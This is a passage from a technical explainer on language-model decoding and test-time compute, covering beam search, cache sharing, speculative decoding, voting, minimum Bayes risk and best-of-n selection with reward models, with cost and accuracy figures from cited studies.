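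In *From Bits to Rounds*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) timed batched passes. A batch took hardly longer than a single text for up to about two candidates on an H100 and about four on Nvidia's newer B200. Beyond that, each additional candidate added about 0.005 seconds, while a pass on one text took more than 0.02 seconds. At those rates, ten candidates on an H100 would take about 0.06 seconds, three times as long as one.

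However, Fu and colleagues used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several per pass, in any order. They ran it in blocks of 64 tokens, so each candidate added at least 64 positions to the arithmetic. Five candidates meant at least 320 positions, which is past the theoretical limit of 295. A left-to-right model adds only one position per candidate, so it should handle many more candidates before the time per step rises noticeably.

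### Many users on one GPU

A server that handles many requests at once has less idle capacity. It reads the weights once per step for all users, but it has to store and read a separate cache for each text. In the Llama example, the weights leave 64 GB of the H100's memory free, enough for the caches of 119 texts of 4,096 tokens, or for 29 users with four beams each if the beams share no cache. If each user's beams share a prompt of 3,584 tokens and differ only in the remaining 512, each user needs space for 5,632 tokens instead of 16,384, and 86 users fit.

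| Method | Cache per user | Users | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.54 GB | 119 | 24 ms | 5,000 |
| Four beams, nothing shared | 2.15 GB | 29 | 23 ms | 1,240 |
| Four beams, prompt shared | 0.74 GB | 86 | 24 ms | 3,600 |

These are upper limits, since a real server also needs memory for temporary results. Each user waits about as long for a token in all three cases, because the GPU reads its whole memory at every step, but using beams lowers throughput. Without sharing, four beams cut throughput to a quarter and quadruple the arithmetic.

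The figures in the last row also hold only if the GPU reads the shared prompt once for all four beams. If the program stores the prompt once but still reads it separately for every beam, each step reads about 200 GB and takes 60 milliseconds. Throughput then falls to about 1,400 tokens per second, not much better than with no sharing.

Contrastive search needs less memory than beam search if the program shares the cache among candidates, which differ only in their last token. Each additional candidate then adds 0.13 MB. The program also has to keep the last-layer representation of every earlier token for the degeneration penalty, which adds about 34 MB for a 4,096-token text. About 112 users would fit in memory, nearly as many as with greedy decoding, but each would still need k times the arithmetic for k candidates.

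### Sharing the cache in blocks

Beams in a search always share the prompt and usually share much of the text after it, because they tend to be nearly identical. A program that gives each beam its own cache stores the shared text b times. It also has to copy a large part of a cache whenever two new beams extend the same previous beam.

vLLM avoids most of this by dividing the cache into blocks, each of which holds the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens. A beam's cache is then a list of blocks, and several lists can contain the same one. *How vLLM Can Be Applied to Other Decoding Scenarios* gives an example with four beams, in which all four use the same three blocks and each of two pairs shares one more. The program counts how many beams use each block and frees the block when the count reaches 0. When a beam has to add a token to a partly filled block that others also use, it first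 gets its own copy of that block, a technique known as copy-on-write.

The saving depends mainly on how long the prompt is relative to the answer. In the example above, sharing the 3,584-token prompt reduces the cache by 66 percent. With a 512-token prompt and a 3,584-token answer, sharing the prompt alone saves only 9 percent, and any further saving depends on how long the beams stay identical.

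### Trie-based beam search

A trie, or prefix tree, stores the shared beginning of several texts once and branches where they differ. Chan and colleagues keep the whole beam in one such tree, with a single cache that stores shared tokens only once. In their example with three beams, the tree holds 12 tokens, while separate caches would hold 21.

Putting all the beams in one cache creates two problems. First, a new token would normally attend to everything in the cache, including tokens from other beams. The program therefore applies a mask that limits each token to its own branch, and it numbers each token by its position in its own text rather than in the cache. Second, tokens from dropped beams stay in memory. Removing them at every step would be slow, so the program clears them out at intervals.

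Chan and colleagues tested this with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on older V100 GPUs. They measured peak memory, not counting the weights, per token of prompt and answer. The ordinary program in this comparison is the beam search in Hugging Face's Transformers library:

| Task (average prompt) | Beam width | MB per token, ordinary | MB per token, trie | Tokens per second, ordinary | Tokens per second, trie |
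|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (910 tokens) | 3 | 4.06 | 1.51 | 7.50 | 8.01 |
| News summaries | 15 | 19.95 | 1.55 | 4.32 | 6.14 |
| Meeting summaries (4,133 tokens) | 9 | 13.21 | 1.56 | 2.37 | 5.15 |
| Meeting summaries | 15 | out of memory | 1.57 | – | 4.43 |
| Programs (181 tokens) | 3 | 3.40 | 1.51 | 7.91 | 7.85 |
| Programs | 15 | 16.16 | 3.31 | 6.13 | 6.21 |

Greedy decoding produced 8.96 tokens per second on the news summaries. Ordinary beam search with 15 beams was about half as fast, which fits the bandwidth argument's prediction that the slowdown would be much less than fifteenfold. The trie helped most with long prompts. On the programs, where the prompts were short, it saved less memory and hardly changed the speed.

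Part of the memory saving comes from the trie version processing the prompt only once, rather than from the cache during generation. The ordinary program copies the prompt b times before prefill, then computes a score for each of the 32,064 tokens in the vocabulary at every position of every copy. Copying the prompt also multiplies the prefill arithmetic by b, an increase that the formula for beam search does not include.

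The speeds also depend heavily on the software. Greedy decoding ran at 9 tokens per second, or about 110 milliseconds per token, although a V100 can read this model's weights in less than 10 milliseconds. Overhead must have taken most of the time, so the speedup could be quite different in a more efficient program.

In principle, the two versions return the same texts. Their scores were nearly equal on news summaries and close on programs. On meeting summaries with a beam width of 3, the ordinary version scored 0.130 and the trie version 0.149, though Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant differences.

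In the final version of the paper, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2025) report results for three models with different forms of attention, including Llama 3.1 8B. They found 4 to 8 times less memory use and up to 2.4 times the speed. Llama stores fewer keys and values per token than Phi-3.5-mini, so its cache is smaller to begin with.

### Speculative beam decoding

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the GPU has to read the large model's weights. A small model drafts several tokens, one after another. The large model then computes probabilities for all of them in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one token. The program accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for it and q is the small model's. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft.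 These steps ensure that the final text follows the large model's probabilities exactly.

*Dynamic-Width Speculative Beam Decoding for LLM Inference* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) extended this to beam sampling, the version of beam search that randomly draws the partial texts it keeps. The small model runs its own beam sampling for several steps, with a wider beam than the final one because the large model will reject some drafts. The drafts form a set of trees, one growing from each current beam. The large model processes all the trees in a single pass, and the program then checks them one step at a time, continuing as long as enough drafted texts survive. When too few do, it draws replacements and starts a new round.

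If a drafted step passes the check with probability a, and the small model drafts γ steps, the average number of steps per pass of the large model is:

(1 − a^(γ+1)) / (1 − a)

With four drafted steps, this gives 2.8 steps per pass if a is 0.7 and 4.1 if a is 0.9. The program adjusts the beam width at each step so that a stays high. It requires more texts to survive where the two models agree and fewer where they differ, so that one difficult token doesn't end the round.

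Qin and colleagues compared the method with ordinary beam sampling on questions about short passages and on writing database queries. At the same quality, the method was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast and used 1.8 to 2.5 times less energy. Most of the energy saving probably comes from moving less data, since memory operations account for much of a language model's energy use.

A variant of the method also saves memory: it keeps only the most probable text at the end of each round, so it needs a single cache. On MT-Bench, a set of varied tasks that GPT-4 grades, this variant scored the same as beam sampling with a width of 5. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it produced 17.8 tokens per second at 22.9 joules per token, while beam sampling produced 10.5 tokens per second at 33.3 joules per token. SpecInfer, a speculative method that keeps only one text, was faster and used less energy than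 either, with 20.2 tokens per second at 19.8 joules per token, but it scored 3.46 out of 10, compared with 4.11 for the variant.

Speculative decoding, like extra beams, relies on idle arithmetic capacity. On a server that already processes hundreds of tokens per pass, drafted tokens compete with other users' tokens for that capacity, so the gain should be smaller than in these tests.

### Support in serving software

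Beam search is awkward for a server even when the GPU has room for it. Greedy decoding and sampling extend each text independently, but with beam search the program has to collect the scores of all b texts at each step, rank them, drop some and duplicate others before it can start the next step. When a step takes only 5 milliseconds on the GPU, a few milliseconds of this bookkeeping add a lot to the total time.

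This was part of a wider problem for vLLM. In *vLLM's V1 Engine Architecture*, simon-mo writes that the old scheduler went through every running request at every step in Python, a slow programming language. The plan for the new engine was to schedule the next step while the GPU was still working on the current one. This is hard to do with beam search because the texts to continue aren't known until the current step finishes. The plan also included removing beam search from the engine and finding a way to emulate it from outside.

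vLLM's documentation now lists beam search as a separate module. It submits the partial texts to the engine as new requests, collects the log probabilities and does the ranking itself. This would mean recomputing the whole text each time if the engine didn't recognize beginnings that it had already processed. The new engine does this by default, a feature known as prefix caching, and it costs less than 1 percent of throughput even when no beginnings match.

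Some models have a separate encoder that processes the input, such as a recording, before the decoder writes any text. The encoder should run once per input, but according to vLLM's documentation, it currently runs again for every new beam. With five beams and a 100-token answer, that could mean about 500 runs instead of one.

vLLM also planned to drop an option called best_of, which generated several complete answers and returned the one with the highest total log probability. WoosukKwon, in *Deprecation of the best_of Sampling Parameter in vLLM V1*, gives low usage, industry trends, simplicity and performance as the reasons.

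Other serving programs offer beam search, though not always at full speed. When developers added it to a new part of Nvidia's TRT-LLM, they noted that its performance needed improvement and that it didn't yet run fully in parallel with the GPU's work. xLLM's *Offline Inference* describes a separate beam search function in the Chinese retailer JD's open-source engine. Its example uses a beam width of 2 and retrieves the four most probable tokens at each step, which matches the usual practice of filling a beam of width b from the best 2b extensions.

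Contrastive search has even less support. Its code is now in a community repository outside the core Transformers library. To use the method, you have to name it in the call that generates text and allow the library to run code downloaded from the repository. Hugging Face's *contrastive-search* page showed 48 downloads in the previous month. According to that page, a larger candidate pool increases the computation. The method does not suit most serving programs well, because it needs the last-layer representations of all earlier tokens, whereas other decoding methods need only the probabilities.

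### Where beam search is still common

Beam search came from speech recognition and remains standard there. Many current systems are transducers, in which an encoder processes the recording and a much smaller network writes the text. Grigoryan, Bataev and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Limits of Beam Search Decoding for Transducer-based ASR models*, report that earlier beam search methods made these systems as much as 5 to 10 times slower than greedy decoding, and that they reduced the difference to between 10 and 20 percent.

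The old programs handled recordings one after another during the search and treated each partial transcript as a separate object. The new version processes many recordings and all their beams in one batch, and it stores the transcripts as a tree. A transducer can reach the same transcript in several ways, so the program finds and merges duplicates by comparing a short numerical code for each transcript instead of all the words. It also records the sequence of GPU operations once and replays it, so the GPU doesn't wait for a separate instruction each time. In one test, this change alone doubled the speed.

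The table shows how many seconds of audio the whole system processed per second, on a set of spoken commands for home assistants:

| Beam width | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 983 |
| 4 | 39 | 925 |
| 12 | 13 | 834 |

With the old program, 12 beams took 16 times as long as one, which is more than the increase in arithmetic. With the new program, 12 beams took 18 percent longer than one. The encoder makes up most of the work in a large batch, and it runs only once per recording however wide the beam is. With 32 recordings at a time, the search alone still took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

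Beam search is worth the extra computation and memory mainly because it lets a second model influence the choice. On recordings of business calls, beam search alone hardly reduced errors. A model trained on about 1,000 hours of speech got 14.65 percent of the words wrong with greedy decoding and 14.57 percent with beam search. Adding scores from a simple language model trained on text from the same field lowered the error rates to 13.14 percent with greedy decoding and 11.43 percent with beam search.

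Generative recommendation is a newer use of beam search. A shop or video service gives each item an identifier made of a few tokens, and a model reads a user's history and writes the identifier of the item the user may want next. The service needs a ranked list, and beam search with a width of 100 supplies 100 different items in order of probability. This adds little computation because the identifiers are so short. If the history takes 2,000 tokens and an identifier takes three, processing the history gives the probabilities for the first identifier token. Only two more steps are needed, which process 200 tokens with 100 beams. The total is 2,200 tokens, about 10 percent more than the 2,002 for greedy decoding. vLLM's *All Posts* page lists a 2026 announcement of vLLM-GR, a system for running such recommendation models efficiently.

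## Selecting or combining complete answers

Beam search and contrastive search compare continuations token by token. A program can also generate n complete answers to the same question, then return the one that most attempts agree on, the one that most resembles the others, or the one that a separate scorer rates highest. This only helps if the attempts differ, so the program samples them, often at a temperature of about 0.7.

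### Majority voting

Majority voting suits questions with a short final answer, such as a number or a letter. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as self-consistency, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The program samples n chains of reasoning, takes the final answer from each and returns the most frequent one. Two chains that reach 18 by different routes count as two votes for 18. The method needs no scorer and no further training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting over 40 chains raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

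As n grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer. This answer doesn't need an absolute majority. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and two wrong answers 30 percent each. A single attempt is usually wrong, but enough votes will almost always pick the correct answer. If one of the wrong answers has the 40 percent instead, voting makes the result worse. The table shows how often the vote is correct in each case, with ties settled at random:

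| Attempts | Correct answer 40%, wrong answers 30% and 30% | Correct answer 30%, wrong answers 40% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 42% | 29% |
| 100 | about 81% | about 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the number of attempts only on questions like the one in the middle column, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states this as a general rule. A real test contains both kinds of question, so its overall accuracy approaches the share on which the correct answer leads, and further votes then add nothing. The guide puts the start of diminishing returns at about 40 attempts.

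The program can also vote before every chain has finished. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested a variant that starts many chains, stops when the first few are complete and votes among those. This saves time, and with some models the chains that finish first are also more often right. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61 percent of its short chains and 48 percent of its long ones. Qwen3-32B did better with long chains on hard problems, at 45 percent compared with 22 percent for short ones, so stopping early would discard its better answers.

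### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Voting works only if the program can tell when two answers are the same. Two good translations of a sentence rarely match word for word, so each would get one vote. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Eikema and Aziz proposed for translation, replaces exact agreement with a measure of similarity, u, and chooses the text with the highest expected similarity to whatever else the model might write:

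choice = the candidate c that maximizes Σ_y P(y | x) × u(c, y)

The sum runs over all possible texts y. Suppose there are only three, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. B and C are close paraphrases with a similarity of 0.8, while A has a similarity of 0.1 to each. Every text has a similarity of 1 to itself.

- A scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46.
- B scores 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.58.
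- C also scores 0.58, by the same calculation.

A is the mode, but it loses because B and C raise each other's scores. A would win if the similarity between B and C were below 0.4, so the result depends heavily on the similarity measure. If the measure gives a pair of answers 1 when their final numbers match and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as majority voting. If only identical texts count as similar, the method returns the mode.

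With a real model, the program can't sum over all texts, so it draws n samples and averages each one's similarity to the rest. Like voting, this method can fail when the model often makes the same mistake in different words, because the mistaken answers raise each other's averages.

Wording is a poor measure of similarity for program code, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. DiffCodeGen, a method by He and colleagues, compares what the programs do instead. It uses an automatic testing tool to find inputs that reach different parts of one candidate program, then runs all the candidates on those inputs. It sorts the candidates into two groups by their behavior and returns the most central member of the larger group. The selection requires no tests written in advance and no further calls to the language model. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, with models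 running on local machines, the whole method took a fifth as long as earlier methods that use the model to select.

### Beams as a measure of uncertainty

Agreement among answers can also show how far to trust the answer the program returns. The usual method is to draw about ten random samples and measure how much they differ from that answer. This works less well for short factual answers, because the samples often repeat. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that for answers of two to four tokens, 30 to 50 percent of the samples repeated earlier ones.

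They use the final texts of a beam search instead, which are always different. Since the b texts in the beam aren't random draws, each one gets a weight w_i, equal to its probability divided by the total probability of the beam:

uncertainty = Σ_i w_i × (1 − s(b_i, y))

Here y is the answer whose uncertainty is being measured, b_i is a text in the beam, and s is a similarity between 0 and 1, which a separate language model estimates from whether one text implies the other. Suppose the beam holds the answer itself with probability 0.5, a paraphrase with 0.2 and a contradictory answer with 0.1. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.8, gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. If the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the answer and the contradictory answer has 0, the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.15.

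The estimate ignores everything outside the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that it is still more accurate, on average, than an estimate from b random samples if the beam holds more than 1 − 1/(2√b) of the total probability. With ten beams, the threshold is 84 percent. Only 22.7 percent of the questions they checked met this condition. However, the condition assumes the worst case for the missing texts, so the beam estimate can still be more accurate when the beam holds less of the probability.

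They tested six models on six sets of questions, with ten candidates per question, and used the same measure as Hashimoto and colleagues, on which 100 is a perfect score. Replacing samples with weighted beams raised this method's score for all six models, by between 0.1 and 4.6 points. The largest gain was for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, but it raised the score only to 25.2, below the 29.2 that the answer's probability alone scored for that model. The advantage of beams also disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, where random samples repeat less often. In this form, the estimate requires access to the model's probabilities. A service that already runs beam search would need to add only the similarity comparisons.

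### Best-of-n and its scorer

Best-of-n generates n answers, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. If the scorer is a complete set of tests or a proof checker, the method succeeds whenever at least one answer is correct. Most questions have no such check, so developers train a model to predict whether an answer is good. An outcome reward model scores the complete answer, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

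Human graders can label the steps for training, but this is expensive. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, obtained labels more cheaply by having the model finish the problem several times from each step of a solution and recording how often it reached the correct answer. A process reward model trained on these records estimates the chance of success from any partial solution.

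The program can combine scores with votes by adding up the scores of all attempts that share a final answer. Suppose that six attempts give these results:

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0.6, 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Majority voting returns 7, plain best-of-n returns 12, and the weighted version returns 15. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B, taking the highest-scoring answer gave 83.0 to 85.8 percent, depending on how the researchers combined the step scores. Majority voting gave 86.8 percent, and adding up the scores of identical answers gave 86.6 to 87.0 percent. With a better scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, all the rules gave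 between 87.4 and 87.8 percent. Voting protects against a single answer that the scorer badly overrates, which rarely happens with a good scorer.

### What happens when many attempts exploit the scorer's errors

Every additional attempt is another chance to find a correct answer, and another chance to produce a wrong one that the scorer likes. Suppose that a model is correct in 30 percent of attempts, and that the scorer gives correct answers 0.8 and ordinary wrong answers 0.3. One attempt in a hundred contains a persuasive mistake that scores 0.95. Best-of-n is then correct if at least one attempt is correct and none contains the persuasive mistake, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ:

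| Attempts | Chance that best-of-n is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

The scorer judges 99 percent of attempts correctly, yet the method does far worse with 300 attempts than with one. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-n, true quality must rise and then fall when the scorer is imperfect in certain ways.

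How soon the fall begins depends on the scorer. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) analyzed a simple statistical model in which a judge chooses among n numerical predictions. If the judge is close to the truth, more predictions always reduce the error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n² when the judge is perfect. If the judge is far from the truth, increasing n beyond an optimal value can increase the error. They found similar behavior when one language model judged another's answers to GSM8K problems.

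Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for the limit. They treat each score as the true quality of a candidate plus random noise of typical size σ. One candidate is correct, and its quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. Because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one, the best wrong candidate gains a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus reaches the quality gap when the number of candidates is:

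n̂ = 1 + e^(Δ² / 2σ²)

n̂ is 2.6 if the gap equals the noise, 8.4 if it is twice the noise, and 91 if it is three times the noise, so a slightly better scorer allows many more candidates. But n̂ is only the number of candidates at which the best wrong score equals the correct one on average. In this model, the top-scoring candidate is still more likely to be correct than one picked at random, however many candidates there are. Accuracy falls below that of a single attempt only if the scorer overrates some particular kind of wrong answer, like the persuasive mistake in the example.

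Most remedies make the program rely less on extreme scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a way to tune how strongly the program optimizes the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that scorers make mistakes on answers unlike those in their training data, and it corrects the scores pessimistically. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists another method for imperfect scorers, which combines best-of-n with minimum Bayes risk decoding so that an answer needs both a high score and some resemblance to the other attempts.

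### Beam search over reasoning steps

Best-of-n spends as much on an attempt that goes wrong in the first line as on one that goes wrong in the last. A process reward model can catch the early mistake, so the program can stop that attempt and spend the computation on a better one. The result is a beam search with reasoning steps in place of tokens and a verifier's scores in place of the model's own probabilities. The version that Snell and colleagues used works like this:

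1. Sample n different first steps.
2. Have the verifier score each of them.
3. Keep the best n/m and drop the rest.
4. Sample m next steps from each one kept, which gives n partial solutions again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete or the search has run for 40 rounds.
6. Add up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, and return the answer with the highest total.

With n = 16 and m = 4, the search keeps four partial solutions and tries four continuations of each. Unlike ordinary beam search, it draws the continuations at random, so two runs can give different answers.

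Selecting after each step can succeed much more often than selecting among complete answers. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt is correct with probability 1/32, so four attempts include a correct one 12 percent of the time. If the program instead samples four versions of each step and a perfect verifier keeps a correct one whenever one exists, it succeeds with probability (1 − 1/16)⁵, or 72 percent. Both methods generate 20 steps. If the verifier recognizes a correct step only 80 percent of the time, the success rate of stepwise selection drops to 24 percent, because a mistake at any of the five selections ruins the solution. Best-of-4 uses the verifier to select only once, so the same error rate lowers its success rate from 12 to about 10 percent.

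*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of beam search that ignores rarely sampled tokens. The search ranks partial answers by estimated probability and uses a reward model only at the end. The paper proves that a number of samples growing only polynomially with the length of the answer is enough to keep the correct answer in the beam. In the known guarantees for best-of-n, the number of samples can grow exponentially with length.

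The theorem requires the beginning of the correct answer to be more probable than any other beginning of the same length. The correct token is then the most probable one at every step, so greedy decoding would find the answer in one attempt. The result is therefore useful mainly in the paper's setting, where the program can draw samples but has no access to the model's probabilities. If the condition doesn't hold, a beam of width 1 can lose the correct answer at least three times in four, however many samples the program draws. The main experiments used a simulated language model.

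### When searching by steps beats best-of-n

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition math problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They measured the generation budget in complete answers, from 4 to 256. Beam search did much better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-n. On the easier problems, a larger budget made beam search worse because it found solutions that the verifier overrated, such as those with repetitive steps that had little content or those with only one or two steps. Beam search stayed ahead on moderately hard problems, and neither method made much progress on the hardest.

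Lookahead search, a more powerful method, generally did worse than both other methods at equal budgets. Before scoring a step, it generated up to three further steps to see where that step led, which should make the scores more accurate. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 answers. However, the researchers measured difficulty by sampling 2,048 answers to each problem and did not count these in the budget.

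Later studies found that whether search beats best-of-n depends heavily on the verifier and the model. Liu and colleagues tried several process reward models, most of them trained on output from a different model than the one they were scoring. With Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow verifiers, best-of-n usually beat search, and search sometimes did worse than majority voting. With the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math verifiers, search did better than best-of-n and kept improving as the compute budget grew. A verifier that misjudges unfamiliar text does more damage in search because its scores guide every step.

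They also tested Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes and found that search generally worked better for small models and best-of-n for large ones. Models below 7 billion parameters did better with best-of-n on easy problems and with beam search on hard ones, while the 72-billion model did best with best-of-n at every level of difficulty. Liu and colleagues explain that a strong model can reason well without guidance at each step. For models between these sizes, splitting the search into separate trees worked best on easy and medium problems. Like diverse beam search, this prevents continuations of one early high-scoring candidate from filling the whole beam.

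Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among those generated. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model led independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. With 32 solutions each, search trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on the harder MATH problems. To find out why, they examined failed searches guided by a verifier that predicts the chance of a correct final answer. In 77 to 89 percent of them, the search at some step had partial solutions that could have led to the correct answer, but dropped them all based on the verifier's scores.

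Search generated eight candidates per step for every solution it finished, so it used more computation than independent sampling, yet it still fell behind. But coverage favors independent attempts, because they don't share beginnings and no verifier has narrowed them down. A user who wants one answer still has to pick it out of those attempts. This need for selection may explain why Yu and colleagues found that search fell furthest behind on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues found that it helped there. When only a few attempts in a hundred are correct, independent sampling may produce a correct answer that the final selection misses.

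The most direct evidence on the choice of scorer comes from Dalal and colleagues. They ran the same search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was the Math-Shepherd verifier, and the other was the model's own perplexity, which rewards text that the model finds probable. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Verifier, width 1 | Verifier, width 4 |
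|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Wider search helped all three models when the verifier scored the candidates, but none of them when perplexity did. In one subject, the two best scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44 percent of the selections by perplexity, so the choice was close to random. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these gaps, and comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions, before using a wider search. Their results don't show whether search beats best-of-n, because they compared search only with a single attempt, even though at width 4 the program generated and scored up to 16 candidates per step.

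Agarwal and colleagues found the same weakness in beam search when it ranks texts by probability alone. Across eight open models, widening the beam either lowered accuracy on competition math and graduate-level science questions or left it unchanged. With DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply at beam widths above 2.

A program can generate more candidates where the scores look promising, instead of a fixed number at every step. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) describes a method that estimates from a few samples how high the best scores from each partial answer are likely to go, then gives more attempts to the most promising ones. This method scored higher than best-of-n with the same computation. But an imperfect scorer can be exploited, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer.

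### What each method costs

The table shows how much computation each method needs for n candidates, with T tokens per answer and S reasoning steps. The example uses 16 candidates, 1,000 tokens and 10 steps.

| Method | Generated tokens | Scorer calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | T | none | 1,000 tokens |
| Majority voting | nT | none | 16,000 tokens |
| Minimum Bayes risk | nT | n(n − 1)/2 comparisons | 16,000 tokens, 120 comparisons |
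| Best-of-n | nT | n | 16,000 tokens, 16 calls |
| Beam search over steps | about nT | nS | 16,000 tokens, 160 calls |
| The same, looking 3 steps ahead | about 4nT | nS | 64,000 tokens, 160 calls |

The comparison count applies when similarity is the same in both directions. Estimating uncertainty from b beams of T tokens each requires processing bT tokens and making b comparisons, so ten beams for a five-token answer require 50 tokens and ten comparisons.

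When researchers describe two compute budgets as equal, they usually count only the number of candidate answers, which leaves out two large sources of computation. One is answer length. Liu and colleagues found that with the same model and the same nominal budget, searching with one verifier used nearly twice as many tokens as searching with another. The verifier that led to longer answers was trained on longer examples.

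The verifier also adds computation, and it is often as large as the model it scores. In the example, if it keeps its own key-value cache between steps, it reads 16,000 tokens, no more than in best-of-n. It reads 88,000 if it starts from the beginning at every call. Liu and colleagues also paired a 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter verifier, so reading a token took about ten times as much arithmetic as generating one. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with the larger one raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.0 to 91.0 percent and let the model solve one more of the 30 AIME problems.

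The methods also differ in how long the user waits. The attempts in majority voting and best-of-n are independent, so a server with spare capacity can run them in parallel. According to *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025), the waiting time then grows only modestly with n. It depends mostly on the longest attempt. Beam search over steps has to wait after every step for the slowest candidate and then for the verifier, so the example has ten pauses instead of one.

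## What the extra computation buys in measured quality

Beam search and contrastive search nearly always take more computation than greedy decoding, but they improve the results only on some tasks. Beam search often helps a little on closed tasks, such as math problems and translation, where only a limited range of answers is acceptable. Contrastive search is far better than greedy decoding or beam search on open-ended tasks, such as continuing a story, but ordinary sampling reaches similar automatic scores there without extra computation.

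### Fourteen methods on the same models

In the broadest comparison, from 2024, Shi and colleagues tested 14 decoding methods on Meta's Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old. For each task, they tried several settings of each method and reported the best result. The table shows results for four of the methods on the base model with 7 billion parameters. MBPP is a set of 500 short Python problems. The last two rows are open-ended tasks.

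| Task (measure) | Greedy | Beam search | Contrastive search | Temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K math (% correct) | 13.9 | 17.2 | 14.6 | 16.3 |
| MBPP programs (% correct) | 17.8 | 19.4 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 28.8 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| XSum summaries (ROUGE-L) | 27.2 | 21.9 | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| News articles (MAUVE) | 40.1 | 41.3 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Stories (MAUVE) | 13.1 | 17.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

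On GSM8K, beam search solved 44 more of the 1,319 problems than greedy decoding, and contrastive search solved 10 more. Beam search was among the best three methods on 8 of the 11 closed data sets, but it did badly on summaries. On news and stories, greedy decoding and beam search produced repetitive text, which explains their low MAUVE scores.

Part of the lead over greedy decoding may come from tuning. Greedy decoding has no settings, so it produced one result per task, while beam search produced two (widths of 4 and 8), contrastive search six and temperature sampling nine. The best of several noisy results is likely to be high partly by chance. When Shi and colleagues used a single setting for all tasks, the average score of temperature sampling fell by about 12 percent. The best temperature on closed tasks was often 0.1 or 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding and too low for stories.

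A method called frustratingly simple decoding did about as well as contrastive search, even though it needs no look-ahead, like momentum decoding and GUARD. It builds a small model from the word sequences in the text so far and lowers the score of any candidate the small model predicts. Its two versions scored 96.4 and 98.4 on news articles and about 17 percent on GSM8K, and ran as fast as greedy decoding.

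### Two measurements of contrastive search's speed

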